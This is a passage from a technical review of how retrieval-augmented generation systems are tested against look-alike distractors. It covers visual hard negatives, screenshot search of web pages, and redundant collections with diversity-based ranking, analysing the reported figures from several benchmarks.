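| VisRAG-Slide (slides) | 15.3 | 17.2 | 1.8 |
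| VisRAG-Doc (scanned manuals and forms) | 28.5 | 27.1 | 4.0 |
| VisRAG-ArXiv (research papers) | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| All eight | 20.2 | 19.3 | 11.0 |

Ji describes scores in the mixed condition as falling between those for gold evidence alone and distractors alone, and treats the gap between gold alone and mixed as a measure of how easily distractors mislead a model. The overall averages follow that order, but only 17 of the 48 combinations of model and question set do. In 20, adding distractors raised the score, and in 11, the score was higher with distractors alone than with gold evidence alone.

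The average drop of 0.9 points depends on a few extreme results. Phi-4 fell from 27.9% to 2.4% on MRAG-Bench and from 32.1% to 6.7% on plots when Ji added distractors. Without those two results, the average is a gain of 0.2 points. Pixtral-12B scored 0.9% on WebQA with the gold evidence and 25.6% with only distractors, which looks more like a fault in the run or the scoring than an effect of the evidence. Without that result as well, the average is a drop of 0.4 points. Ji's paper is also inconsistent about the LLaVA baseline, which scores 47.8% on the filtered questions in the text but between 8.7% and 34.6% in the table for the separate question sets.

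Readers clearly do badly on plots, slides and scanned documents when the gold page is missing, but MRAG-Suite provides no good evidence about how much look-alike images hurt when the gold evidence is present. Its gold-only scores are near 20%, which leaves little room for a drop, and it has no condition with random images for comparison.

### Building visual hard negatives

A wrong article can resemble the photo in two ways. It may be about a different thing that looks similar, as with two plants of the mint family. Or it may be about exactly the photographed thing when the answer is in another article, as with Scammonden Reservoir. The same check can't handle both, so the procedure depends on the kind of question:

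1. Embed the collection's pictures with the image encoder of the system under test. Take the 50 pictures most similar to the question's photo, leaving out the gold document's.
2. Ask a vision-language model whether each picture shows the same thing as the photo, and convert its preference for "Yes" over "No" into a score between 0 and 1: w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_yes − z_no)/γ)). Here z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two words, and a larger γ pulls w towards 0.5.
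3. If the gold document is about the photographed thing, score the gold document's picture in the same way and drop every candidate that comes close to it. With a gold score of 0.95 and a margin of 0.2, that means everything above 0.75. These are probably other pictures of the same thing, and their articles may contain the answer.
4. If the answer is in a related article, as in RETINA, skip the previous step and make sure to include the photographed thing's own article.
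5. Sort the remaining candidates into four bands by score and draw two from each, so that the set isn't all of one difficulty.
6. Check the text and the pictures of each chosen article for the answer.
7. For the control condition, draw the same number of random articles with similar text length and image size.

The search, score, threshold and bands come from *Beyond Visual Similarity* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used them to train a retriever. The other steps adapt the method to testing. In the paper's example, the photo shows the raven *Corvus albicollis*, and EVA-CLIP, a strong image encoder, ranked four other birds above the correct species. Recall@1 on InfoSeek was 20.3% after training with random negatives, 47.1% with EVA-CLIP's look-alikes, and 53.1% with look-alikes that had passed the same-thing check.

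On 20,000 labelled pairs of images, the vision-language model's score distinguished pairs showing the same thing from pairs showing different things with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.79 for EVA-CLIP similarity. Xu and colleagues used the dataset's labels to pick the pairs showing different things and don't mention choosing pairs that look alike, so the score is probably less reliable when different things look alike.

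If the collection contains both text passages and pictures, the hard negatives should include both. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Vision-Language Dense Retrieval*, trained a retriever with only text passages as hard negatives, and 91.74% of its top ten results were images. With only images as hard negatives, the figure was 1.97%. In each case, the retriever had learned to avoid the format of its hard negatives. A test has a milder version of this problem if every distractor is a picture and the gold document is a text passage, because a reader might pick out the right source by its format.

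Finally, the tester should run the retrievers with the photo alone and the text alone, pool the results as Attimonelli and colleagues did, and remove the questions that either input solves by itself. When annotators checked 4,741 of the remaining queries, only 1,689 were well formed. The others failed mostly because many images fitted the same request. On the cleaned CIRR queries, one retriever's Recall@10 fell from 70.1% to 24.1%. Part of that fall is automatic, because the filter removed queries that the same group of retrievers found easy.

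### One kind of question

RETINA's questions are a narrow selection. The answer is always the title of the gold document and never appears in the article about the photographed thing. The pipeline also discarded every question for which BM25 could find the gold document from the question's words, which makes text search look worse than it would on questions that people actually ask. The collection is English Wikipedia, where most articles have one clear subject and a representative picture, unlike a repair manual with forty photos of similar valves.

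Lee and colleagues present RETINA as a complement to the older benchmarks, and MIMIR's practical value depends on the mix of questions a system receives. EVQA and RETINA search the same collection, so their results can be combined. If one question in ten were like RETINA's unseen questions and the rest like EVQA's, MuKA's Recall@5 would be about 59% and MIMIR's about 63%. With an even split, the figures would be 37% and 51%. Neither benchmark measures the mix in a real system, but a tester can estimate it by sampling a few hundred logged questions and noting which entity's article contains the answer.

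RETINA also uses the photo only to identify something. Once a system identifies Scammonden Reservoir in the photo, it can put the name in the question and search by text. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VC-VQA, a set of 30,000 questions that need the photo or another picture for more than identification. A third of them require a detail visible only in a different picture, such as what a person wore at a particular event. Giving 21 models the names of the things in the photo raised accuracy by about 39 points on the questions that depend on the photo itself, but by only about 1 point on those that depend on a different picture.

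Retrieving similar images barely helped the strongest model there. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 57.1% of the questions correctly with no documents and 57.4% when the system gave it the most similar image with its caption and paragraph. An agent that could crop the photo and search several times raised this to 61.9%, and the gold evidence raised it to 89.9%. Retrieval can also lower accuracy when questions need several sources. In *CrossModalQA* (2026), where the evidence is spread over several articles and images, every multimodal retrieval system tested scored below GPT-4o answering from memory.

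## When pages look alike: searching screenshots of web pages

A system can render web pages in a browser and search screenshots of them instead of extracting their text and pictures. It then doesn't need a parser (software that turns a page's HTML into plain text), which often ruins tables. The drawback is that pages from one website usually share a template that covers most of each screenshot, so the screenshots look alike.

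### Why pages from one site are hard to tell apart

Suppose Brindle Pumps puts its results online, with one page per year. The 2022 and 2023 pages have the same header, fonts and table row labels. Only the year and a couple of dozen figures differ. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts web pages into tiles 875 pixels wide and 1,024 pixels tall. Its embedding model divides each tile into about 875 squares of 32 by 32 pixels and reduces them all to one vector of 2,048 numbers. The text "$412 million" would cover three or four of those squares, less than half a percent of the tile.

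*UISearch* (Ayli, Jalloul and colleagues, 2025) compared image embeddings on 20,396 screenshots of one company's financial software. Cosine similarities between different screens clustered near 1 with the general-purpose encoders CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, but ranged from about 0 to 0.4 with the paper's own embedding, which records the type and position of each button, table and label. A wide range doesn't prove that search works better, since random vectors would also score far apart. But when all the scores are nearly equal, an irrelevant difference such as an extra banner can reorder the results. The paper's embedding wouldn't separate Brindle's two pages either, because their layouts are identical.

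### PixelRAG's index

PixelRAG (Wang et al., June 2026) searches screenshots of all 7.1 million articles in English Wikipedia. A browser renders each article from an offline copy, and the software strips out menus and sidebars, which removes some of the template the pages share. Articles average about four screenshot tiles each, for 30 million in total. A second index holds 3.6 million tiles from 668,000 BBC, AP and CNN news articles.

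Earlier systems for searching page images mostly used multi-vector scoring, with one vector per square. At this scale, that index would take about 6.5 terabytes, while an index with one vector per tile takes about 120 gigabytes and fits in one machine's memory. The smaller index probably makes look-alike pages harder to separate, because a single vector has to summarise the template and the figures together, while a multi-vector score can match one square that shows "2023". Wang and colleagues consider a single vector good enough, but they didn't test a multi-vector index.

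### Training the retriever on look-alike tiles

The training data needed no human labels. The pipeline made it in these steps:

1. It samples a tile from the first 70% of an article, which avoids reference lists, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes a question whose answer is visible in the tile.
2. GPT-4o removes questions that make sense only next to the page, such as one about "the film" that never names the film. This removed 15.1% of 195,079 questions. GPT-4o also has to answer each remaining question from its tile.
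3. The untrained embedding model retrieves the 20 closest tiles for the question.
4. GPT-4o goes down the list, skipping the source tile, and tries to answer the question from each tile alone. A second prompt labels each answer as correct, wrong or impossible to give from the tile.
5. A tile with a correct answer is a false negative, so the pipeline drops it. The first two tiles with either of the other labels become the question's hard negatives. If fewer than two survive, the pipeline discards the question.

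About 40,000 questions remained, and training with the contrastive loss took around three hours on one GPU.

The judge in step 4 sees the tile, the question and GPT-4o's answer, but not the known correct answer. If GPT-4o mistook Brindle's 2022 page for the 2023 one and answered "$388 million", the judge might make the same mistake and label the answer correct. The pipeline would then drop the 2022 page, the best look-alike on the site. Comparing GPT-4o's answer with the known one would catch the error.

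*Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes a filter for page images that needs no language model. It keeps a candidate only if the candidate's similarity to the question is less than 95% of the gold page's. Like other score thresholds, this filter would probably remove many of the most useful look-alikes on a site whose pages share one template.

A tester can also keep the page and change the question. *DocReRank* (2025) has models rewrite a page's question so that it stays as similar as possible but the page no longer answers it. For Brindle's 2023 page, the new question might ask for 2021 revenue. Asking for 2022 would be risky, because the page may list that year in a comparison column. To check the new question, a tester reads one page instead of searching a whole collection. The method was meant for training rerankers, but it would also work as a test, because a reranker should score the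 page high for the original question and low for the rewritten one.

### What each training step added

Wang and colleagues compared five versions of the retriever by how often the reader answered correctly from its results:

| Negatives used in training | Image encoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained base model) | – | 0.725 |
| Other questions' tiles from the same batch | Frozen | 0.710 |
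| The same, plus unfiltered hard negatives | Frozen | 0.723 |
| The same, plus filtered hard negatives | Frozen | 0.770 |
| The same, plus filtered hard negatives | Trained | 0.793 |

Training on other questions' tiles, which are mostly easy to reject, left the retriever slightly worse than before. Unfiltered hard negatives only returned it to its original performance. The filter added 4.7 points, the largest gain of any step. That is a bigger gain than Thakur and colleagues got from deleting false negatives in text training data, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. Besides deleting false negatives, PixelRAG's filter moves down the list to find replacements and discards questions with too few good negatives.

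In the last row, training also includes the image encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into vectors. Earlier work on document images had left it frozen because training it lowered performance. Wang and colleagues suggest that telling near-duplicate web tiles apart requires finer discrimination of small text and table structure.

The test had only 400 questions, so the filter's gain comes to about 19 questions and the image encoder's to about 9. If around 12% of the answers changed between versions, as in MUDDLE, a reliable test would need about 420 questions for the filter and 1,770 for the image encoder. The evidence for the filter is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for training the image encoder is weak.

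The collection in this test also favours the trained versions, because its 7,426 tiles came from the gold articles and the untrained model's top results. It therefore contained the tiles that confuse the untrained model most, but not necessarily those that would confuse the trained ones. On the full index, with 1,000 questions, the gain from the whole training recipe was 5.0 points, compared with 6.8 here.

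Kolavi and Jain (2025), in *M3DR*, recommend the simpler method of training without hard negatives. They trained a retriever for page images in many languages and mined look-alikes by both text and image similarity. They excluded the labelled page but didn't check whether the others contained the answer. In an early experiment, the version trained with hard negatives scored between 46.73 and 50.48 on nDCG@5 (out of 100) at six points in training, and the version without them scored 49.31. They attribute this to unstable training, but the comparison includes only one score for the simpler version, so it can't show which version's scores vary more. Unnoticed false negatives could also explain the result, and in PixelRAG, training with unfiltered hard negatives did no better than an untrained model.

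### Screenshots against text

For the text baseline, Wang and colleagues extracted the same pages with Trafilatura, a widely used parser, and indexed the text with the same untrained embedding model. The reader, a small vision-language model called Qwen3.5-4B, got the top three results. Accuracy is in percent:

| What the reader gets | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Natural Questions | NQ-Tables | Encyclopedic VQA (photo questions) | LiveVQA (news) |
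|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 7.0 | 30.4 | 24.5 | 27.2 | 63.6 |
| Text | 71.6 | 55.9 | 42.5 | 29.6 | 59.0 |
| Screenshots, untrained retriever | 73.8 | 57.9 | 47.0 | 40.7 | 70.3 |
| Screenshots, trained retriever | 78.8 | 58.7 | 48.8 | 45.1 | 70.0 |

On SimpleQA, PixelRAG's screenshot system scored 78.8% and the text system scored 71.6%. Training the screenshot retriever accounted for 5.0 points of the 7.2-point gap, and the text retriever had no such training. With both untrained, the screenshot system led by 2.2 points. The choice of parser mattered much more, as the text system scored 10.9 points lower (60.7%) with mwparserfromhell, which many Wikipedia datasets rely on, than with Trafilatura.

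The choice of reader model also matters. With untrained retrievers, the older Qwen2-VL-7B scored 62.8% with screenshots and 66.3% with text. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model in the comparison, scored 76.9% with screenshots and 71.0% with text. Newer models improved much more with screenshots than with text, so a comparison that uses an old reader will understate the benefit of screenshots.

On news pages, the reader did worse with text retrieval than without retrieval. Each LiveVQA question comes with a news photo and five possible answers. Text search put the right article in the top three for only 16.2% of questions, so the reader mostly saw wrong articles. The formula for whole-system accuracy gives a rough estimate of the harm. If the reader was right every time it had the correct article, it was right on 51% of the other questions. If the correct article didn't help at all, it was right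 on 58% of them. With no documents it scored 63.6%, so the wrong articles lowered its accuracy on those questions by between 5 and 13 points, assuming questions with and without the correct article are about equally easy.

Screenshots raised the share of questions with the right article in the top three to 38.9%. Some of that gain probably comes from the visual shortcut, because a screenshot, unlike a text chunk, can contain the photo that comes with the question. Wang and colleagues also tried retrieving screenshots and converting them to text before passing them to the reader model, which gave 64.5%. On news, finding pages by screenshot therefore added 5.5 points, and reading them as images added another 5.8.

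The gains from fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't carry over to news. The share of questions with the right article in the top three fell from 38.9% to 33.3%, and accuracy went from 70.3% to 70.0%. All the training questions and hard negatives came from Wikipedia tiles, so the retriever presumably learned to ignore Wikipedia's template but not the BBC's. Since the pipeline needs no human labels, a company could run it on its own pages.

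### How an infobox crowds out the answer

Many Wikipedia articles have an infobox, a bordered panel of key facts beside the opening paragraphs. A parser that flattens the page turns the infobox into a dense block of text containing the subject's name and main attributes, which resembles almost any factual question about the subject. One SimpleQA question is which president nominated Elliott Fitch Shepard as a US attorney. Text search found the right article and ranked its infobox first, but the infobox doesn't name the president. The paragraph that names him, Rutherford B. Hayes, ranked 66th. Screenshot search ranked the tile with that paragraph third.

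For a question about the day Salvador Dalí's mother died, the top three text results were Dalí's infobox, a passage about Dalí's wife and part of a reference list. The paragraph with the date ranked 12th, and the reader answered that its documents gave only the year.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to layout, arguing that a bordered panel looks unlike a paragraph even when they share many words. They go too far in calling the visual retriever immune to crowding, because it still ranked an article's opening tile first for 67.1% of questions, compared with 75.9% for the opening chunk in text search. The opening does contain the answer to some of those questions, so neither figure is an error rate.

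To see where each method fails, they had GPT-5.1 check which retrieved items really contained the answer, and grouped these by where on the page the answer was. The figures are the share of questions with such evidence in the top three, in percent:

| Location of the answer | Screenshots | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 34.8 | 23.8 |
| List | 36.9 | 28.6 |
| Infobox | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Paragraph | 63.9 | 44.1 |

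Crowding would explain why the biggest gap is for paragraphs and why text is slightly ahead on infoboxes.

The "overall" row in the paper's table gives 83.8% for screenshots and 77.4% for text, but it doesn't summarise the rows above it. It repeats the article-level recall from the main results, which counts any tile or chunk from the right article, whether or not it contains the answer. Counts elsewhere in the paper do give a proper total. Across 946 questions, the top three results contained evidence for 792 (83.7%) with screenshots and 689 (72.8%) with text. Screenshots alone succeeded on 158 questions and text alone on 55, a difference too large to be due to chance.

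Wang and colleagues attributed 67 of those 158 questions to parser loss, meaning that no text chunk in the top 100 contained the answer. In one clear case, the parser reduced the statistics table in a match report on the 2010 Champions League final to empty separators, so no chunk gave Inter's seven shots on target. But 34 of the 67 questions had answers in ordinary paragraphs, which parsers seldom destroy, so some of those passages probably survived parsing but ranked below 100th.

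A parser can also create look-alikes inside the gold document. In the article on the Morgan Prize, a mathematics award, the parser flattened the list of winners and ran the years together. The reader had the right chunk but gave the honourable mention for 1995 instead of 1996. With the screenshot, it gave the right name.

Better extraction can recover much of what parsers lose. *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) used a small vision-language model to transcribe figure-heavy pages and describe their figures. This closed most of the gap between text search and image search, even for BM25. Keeping the raw HTML is not a good substitute. When Wang and colleagues gave the reader model HTML for the retrieved passages, the tags made the prompts 3.8 times as long and SimpleQA accuracy fell from 71.6% to 59.8%.

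*Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval* (2026) found that text embeddings beat page images on scientific papers, where the running text carries most of the information, but generally did worse than them on ViDoRe, a benchmark of visually rich pages. For 22 of 100 questions that the text retriever seemed to miss, a model judge found an answer in the retrieved documents.

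### Merging collections

A retriever that does well on a small collection may do worse when that collection is part of a larger one. *Visual RAG Toolkit* (Yeroyan, February 2026) tested this by merging three ViDoRe collections into one of 3,006 pages: 1,538 from environmental and governance reports, 1,016 from biomedical lectures and 452 from economics reports. The table compares Recall@5 on the merged collection with the official leaderboard scores, which come from searching only each question's own collection.

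| Retriever | Questions about | Own collection only | Merged collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColPali | Environmental and governance reports | 0.539 | 0.570 |
| ColPali | Biomedical lectures | 0.575 | 0.611 |
| ColPali | Economics reports | 0.272 | 0.244 |
| ColQwen2.5 | Environmental and governance reports | 0.718 | 0.538 |
| ColQwen2.5 | Biomedical lectures | 0.612 | 0.605 |
| ColQwen2.5 | Economics reports | 0.297 | 0.308 |

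Merging seems to do little harm except in one case, where ColQwen2.5 lost 18 points, but the runs must also differ in other ways. Three of the six scores went up, and merging can't cause that because extra pages can push a gold page down the ranking but never up. For the merged run, Yeroyan removed vectors that don't correspond to any part of the page image, such as padding, while the leaderboard runs kept them. The scores therefore reflect both merging and the removal of these vectors, and either change could have caused ColQwen2.5's drop.

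The experiment is also a weak test of look-alikes, because lectures on biomedicine are mostly random distractors for a question about economics. Yeroyan left out ViDoRe's fourth English-language collection because it covers the same subject as the environmental and governance reports, but that overlap would have made it the most useful one to add for testing look-alikes.

Yeroyan mainly tested a faster search, which averages each page's vectors down to a few dozen, uses them to shortlist 256 pages, and then scores the shortlist in full. It was about twice as fast as full scoring on the separate collections and four times as fast on the merged one. ColPali's and ColQwen2.5's results in the top ten barely changed, but the much smaller ColSmol's Recall@5 fell from 0.460 to 0.405 on the environmental and governance reports. Averaging could well blur the few figures that distinguish two pages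 with the same template, so anyone who uses this method on a single website should test it there.

A cleaner merging test would index the gold pages three times with identical settings: alone, with a few thousand pages from other sites, and with the same number of pages that share the gold pages' template.

### Showing the right passage as an image

Screenshots also change how a reader model treats the sources in its prompt. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave multimodal models 170 questions from MS MARCO, each with the gold passage and nine distractors. The distractors were always text, while the gold passage was either text or a picture of the same text in black on white. When the gold passage was in the middle of the prompt, where readers usually do worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.59 points higher with the picture than with the text on ROUGE-L, which measures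 word overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

They suggest rendering relevant passages as images to draw a model's attention to them. But the gold passage was the only image in the prompt, so the model could have identified it by its format alone. They did not run a control in which a distractor was the image. When Wang and colleagues rendered all the retrieved text chunks as images, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 67.4% on SimpleQA and from 59.0% to 56.6% on news. In a real system, the gold passage also isn't labeled. The system could render its top result as an image, but that result would sometimes be a hard negative.

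A misleading source can also be more persuasive as a picture than as text. Lee and colleagues showed models a single passage that contradicted what they already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage more often as a picture than as text, by 32 points on one dataset and 20 on another. For GPT-5.4, the differences were 11 and 3 points, while two older LLaVA models followed the picture 9 to 29 points less often than the text. Misreading doesn't seem to explain these differences, since the three open models they checked, including one of the LLaVA models, transcribed the pictures almost perfectly.

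With real document pages, wrong text can do more harm than wrong images. *Found but Not Read* (2026) compared a reader that had text extracted from the retrieved pages with one that worked from page images. The reader with extracted text scored 0.016 higher when retrieval had found every needed page, but 0.061 lower when it had found only some of them. Text from an unrelated document did no measurable harm. Since which format does more harm varies with the model and the material, a tester should present hard negatives in the format the system will use.

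When every source is a screenshot, extra tiles still lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B on 500 questions, always with the gold tile in the prompt, and its accuracy fell from 95.8% with one retrieved tile to 85.6% with four. The test had no condition with random tiles, so the drop could come from tiles looking alike or from having more images to read. After fine-tuning on prompts that included distractor tiles, the same model scored 94.6% with one tile and 93.6% with four, even though each tile had half as many pixels.

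## When many sources say nearly the same thing

Annual reports, contracts and laws repeat themselves far more than encyclopedia articles do, and this repetition can help or hurt a search. In Brindle's collection, the 2022 report can displace page 40 from the results, but the 2024 report repeats the 2023 figure, so finding it is as good as finding page 40.

The similarity of a collection is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of its passages, and its redundancy is the share of its facts that appear in more than one passage. The non-disclosure agreements that Reuter and colleagues searched are similar but not very redundant, because they share boilerplate but concern different parties.

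### How RedQA credits repeated facts

Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, built a benchmark called RedQA from four collections of 3,200 to 4,100 chunks each. The finance collection has the annual reports of six technology companies, the patent collection has 50 US patent documents, and the legal one has six titles of the US Code. Wikipedia passages serve as the comparison. The pipeline works in six steps:

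1. GPT-5 Nano splits each chunk into single facts, such as the size of Amazon's long-term debt on December 31, 2024.
2. It discards facts that are incomplete or trivial, ranks the rest on qualities such as specificity, and keeps the top three per chunk.
3. For each of these, an embedding search collects facts from other chunks with a cosine of at least 0.5. The threshold is low so that the search misses few equivalents.
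4. GPT-5 Nano decides whether each candidate states the same fact. Two differently worded sentences about the boiling point of water count as the same, but a patent's filing in 2023 and its grant in 2023 do not.
5. GPT-5 gets 100 random facts, picks between one and four that connect, and writes ten versions of a question that needs all of them. Versions that fail any of five logical checks drop out, and the best survivor enters the benchmark.
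6. Every passage that states a needed fact, or an equivalent of it, counts as correct.

The last step removes many of the false negatives that single-page labels create. The benchmark has 2,418 questions and cost about $660 in model fees.

Eight researchers checked 480 of the pipeline's filtering decisions, half of which were rejections. Cho and Lee report that only 4.2% of the 480 were flawed items that the model had kept, but of the 120 questions it had kept, 12 (10%) were flawed. The check didn't cover step 4, on which the labels depend. One sample question asks which framework auditors used to assess a company's internal controls, without naming the company, and its evidence comes from one company's audit. The other companies' auditors presumably used the same framework. If GPT-5 Nano treated their statements as different facts, a retriever that returned one of them would get no credit.

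### From one fact to four

The table gives PerfRecall@10 (every needed fact in the top ten) for Qwen3-8B, one of the strongest of the nine retrievers, in percent:

| Collection | Similarity | Redundancy | All questions | One fact | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 40.7 | 25.1 | 41.5 | 85.7 | 46.5 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Finance | 35.1 | 63.2 | 47.4 | 90.1 | 59.4 | 32.4 | 8.5 |
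| Patents | 29.0 | 49.7 | 63.1 | 94.5 | 71.1 | 54.1 | 27.9 |
| Wikipedia | 8.8 | 1.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 84.9 | 66.4 |

Some decline is unavoidable because a retriever that must find four facts can miss any of them. If it found each finance fact independently 90.1% of the time, it would find all four for 66% of questions (0.901⁴). The actual figure is 8.5%, so compounding alone doesn't explain the decline.

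Cho and Lee also report the average share of needed facts that appear in the top ten, which shows where the rest of the loss comes from. On finance questions that need four facts, Qwen3-8B found an average of only 57.8% of them.

| Collection | Hit rate in one-fact questions | All four found, at that rate | Hit rate per fact in four-fact questions | All four found, at that rate | All four actually found |
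|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 85.7 | 54 | 48.9 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Finance | 90.1 | 66 | 57.8 | 11 | 8.5 |
| Patents | 94.5 | 80 | 74.8 | 31 | 27.9 |
| Wikipedia | 100.0 | 100 | 83.6 | 49 | 66.4 |

Most of the collapse therefore happens because each fact is harder to find when the question also asks for three others. On Wikipedia, the retriever found all four facts more often than it would if it found each one independently, which is normal because some questions have only easy facts. This did not happen in the other three collections. That is consistent with facts competing for places in the retrieved results, although finance fell short of the independence prediction by only about four questions out of 153.

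### How copies use up ten places

Suppose the analyst asks for Brindle's 2023 revenue, its auditor, its headcount and the site of its new factory, and the retriever returns ten passages. The scores are invented.

| Fact | Passages that state it | Their scores | Places in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 | 0.80 to 0.75 | 6 |
| Auditor | 5 | 0.74 to 0.70 | 4 |
| Headcount | 1 | 0.68 | 0 |
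| Factory site | 1 | 0.66 | 0 |

The reader gets only two of the four facts, so PerfRecall@10 counts the question as a failure. With one passage per fact, all four would fit in the first four places. For a question about revenue alone, the six copies would be harmless and would give the retriever six chances to find the answer.

If five of the six revenue passages were instead the matching pages from other years, the six would take up the same places, but only one would contain the 2023 figure. Similar passages with different facts therefore crowd out other information just as copies do, but unlike copies, they don't give the model more places to find the answer.

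Cho and Lee blame crowding for the collapse at four facts, but their four-fact questions also differ from the one-fact questions in other ways. A single question vector has to represent four requests, so it may not lie close to any passage that answers one of them. Some of the longer questions also read like lists, as Cho and Lee acknowledge. One asks for the names of Nvidia's senior executives, the form of most of their pay, the cap on their awards, and how the CEO's arrangement compares. Even on Wikipedia, where almost nothing repeats, the hit rate per fact fell from 100% to 83.6%, so repetition can't explain the whole drop. A tester could check this by searching for each fact with its own question and giving each search a share of the ten places.

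Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) tested crowding directly in *Finding the Right Balance*. They used HotpotQA, whose questions each need two Wikipedia articles, and retrieved five passages per question from about 100 candidates. One question needed "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Ordinary similarity ranking returned the Birthday Honours articles for 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927, but not "George V".

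They then added copies of candidate passages with the sentences in a different order, keeping the number of candidates constant. The top five initially contained 78.7% of the needed articles that were available. This share fell to 71.1% when the added copies equaled 10% of the candidates, 54.5% at 25%, and 52.6% at 100%. It levels off near 50% because copies of one needed article push out the other.

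Half of the copies came from gold passages, which makes the test much harsher than most real collections. Brouillette and colleagues also tested a more natural kind of repetition by cutting passages into overlapping 60-word windows. Even when neighbouring windows shared 75% of their words, ranking scores fell by at most 4.0 points on any of six question sets. On SciFact, where 92% of the questions have a single relevant document, adding copies had little effect.

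### Is similarity the real cause?

Cho and Lee conclude that similarity makes retrieval harder and that redundancy can partly offset this. In the three specialised collections, PerfRecall@10 falls steadily as similarity rises but shows no such pattern with redundancy. Finance is the most redundant collection, yet it is easier than law.

Three collections provide little evidence, because they would fall into the predicted order one time in six even if similarity had no effect. Adding Wikipedia lowers that to one in 24, but Wikipedia also differs from the others in subject, style and question quality. All eight embedding retrievers put the four collections in the same order, but this adds little because they were tested on the same questions. BM25 departs from that order, finding every needed fact for 55.6% of patent questions but only 44.2% of Wikipedia questions, although the Wikipedia passages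 are far less alike.

The similarity measure is also a poor detector of near-duplicates because it averages over all pairs of passages, almost all of which are unrelated. If every passage in the finance collection gained ten near-perfect look-alikes, these near-duplicate pairs would make up 0.3% of all pairs and raise the average by about 0.2 percentage points. The 35.1% for finance mostly reflects six technology companies writing about similar things. Brouillette and colleagues instead measured the share of candidate pairs with a cosine above 0.95. Retrieval began to degrade badly when this share was between 0.12% and 0.30%, or roughly 6 to 15 pairs among 100 candidates.

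Their experiment also found that, with the questions held constant, more copies made retrieval much worse when a question needed two articles, which contradicts the idea that redundancy mostly helps. Redundancy seems to be harmless or useful for one-fact questions and harmful for those that need two articles, while similar passages with different facts are probably bad for both. To measure the two effects separately, a tester could add the same number of passages to one collection in three ways: reworded gold passages, gold passages with the key fact changed, and unrelated passages.

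### Selecting results for diversity

The usual remedy for crowding is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which popular retrieval software offers as a setting. It picks passages one at a time, and each candidate d gets the score

MMR(d) = λ × sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max over s in S of sim(d, s)

where q is the question, S holds the passages already picked, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the result is the ordinary ranking. Smaller values penalise passages that resemble an earlier pick.

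The penalty can't distinguish a copy from a similar page that states a different fact. Suppose Brindle's 2022 page scores 0.82 against the question and ranks first. Page 40 scores 0.81 and has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the 2022 page. A page about staffing scores 0.62 and has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the 2022 page. With λ = 0.7, page 40 gets 0.27 and the staffing page gets 0.30, so the staffing page ranks second.

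Brouillette and colleagues compared ordinary ranking, MMR and a rule that switches between them. The figures are the share of needed articles in the top five, in percent:

| Copies added, relative to the candidates | Ordinary ranking | MMR, λ = 0.7 | Switching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 |
| 5% | 76.7 | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| 10% | 71.1 | 73.0 | 72.9 |
| 25% | 54.5 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
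| 100% | 52.6 | 74.6 | 74.3 |

MMR loses about six points when the candidates are clean and gains 22 when they are full of copies. Answer accuracy followed the same pattern. With Qwen3.8-27B as the reader, switching from ordinary ranking to MMR lowered exact-match accuracy from 50.8% to 47.6% on clean candidates and raised it from 41.7% to 47.8% on candidates with the most copies.

The damage was far greater on some tasks. On ArguAna, which asks for the best counter-argument to a given argument, MMR with λ = 0.5 cut nDCG@10 from 0.383 to 0.002. Brouillette and colleagues explain that the right document lies very close to the question, so any preference for variety discards it.

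Results from other studies are mixed on whether diversity helps. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that MMR consistently lowered nDCG@10 in single-domain collections. *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming* (2026) reports consistent but modest gains in answer quality from selecting for diversity. *Vendi-RAG* (2025) recommends giving diversity more weight for complex questions, such as those with several possible answers. Brouillette and colleagues argue that the studies with gains mostly used redundant candidates or older embedding models. That fits their own results, but they classified the studies after seeing the outcomes.

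Their switching rule uses MMR only when the ordinary top five contains too few distinct documents. It measures this with the Vendi score, which is computed by dividing the passages' similarity matrix by the number of passages and taking the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. Five identical passages score 1, five unrelated ones score 5, and four copies plus one unrelated passage score 1.65. The rule turns on MMR when the score is below the number of facts the question needs, so it would turn on MMR in the last case for a two-fact question. It never does so for a one-fact question, because the score is never below 1.

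The experiments took the number of needed facts from the datasets' annotations, but a live system would have to estimate it. Like MMR, the rule can also miss small differences that matter. If the analyst asks how much Brindle's revenue grew from 2022 to 2023, the answer needs two pages that look almost identical. Five annual pages would count as roughly one document, so the rule would turn on MMR and rank the second page lower. Cho and Lee suggest selecting for diversity to remedy the collapse at four facts, but the risk of losing a needed page this way is greatest in collections of annual reports. For such questions, filtering by company and year before ranking would probably be safer.

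### When the top ten is incomplete

Cho and Lee also measured answers, with GPT-5 Mini as the reader and GPT-5 as the judge. The results are averages over the nine retrievers, in percent:

| Collection | Correct with no documents | Correct with retrieval | PerfRecall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 73.7 | 80.8 | 80.9 |
| Finance | 42.3 | 55.9 | 42.5 |
| Law | 26.1 | 45.8 | 34.8 |
| Patents | 25.0 | 58.4 | 60.6 |

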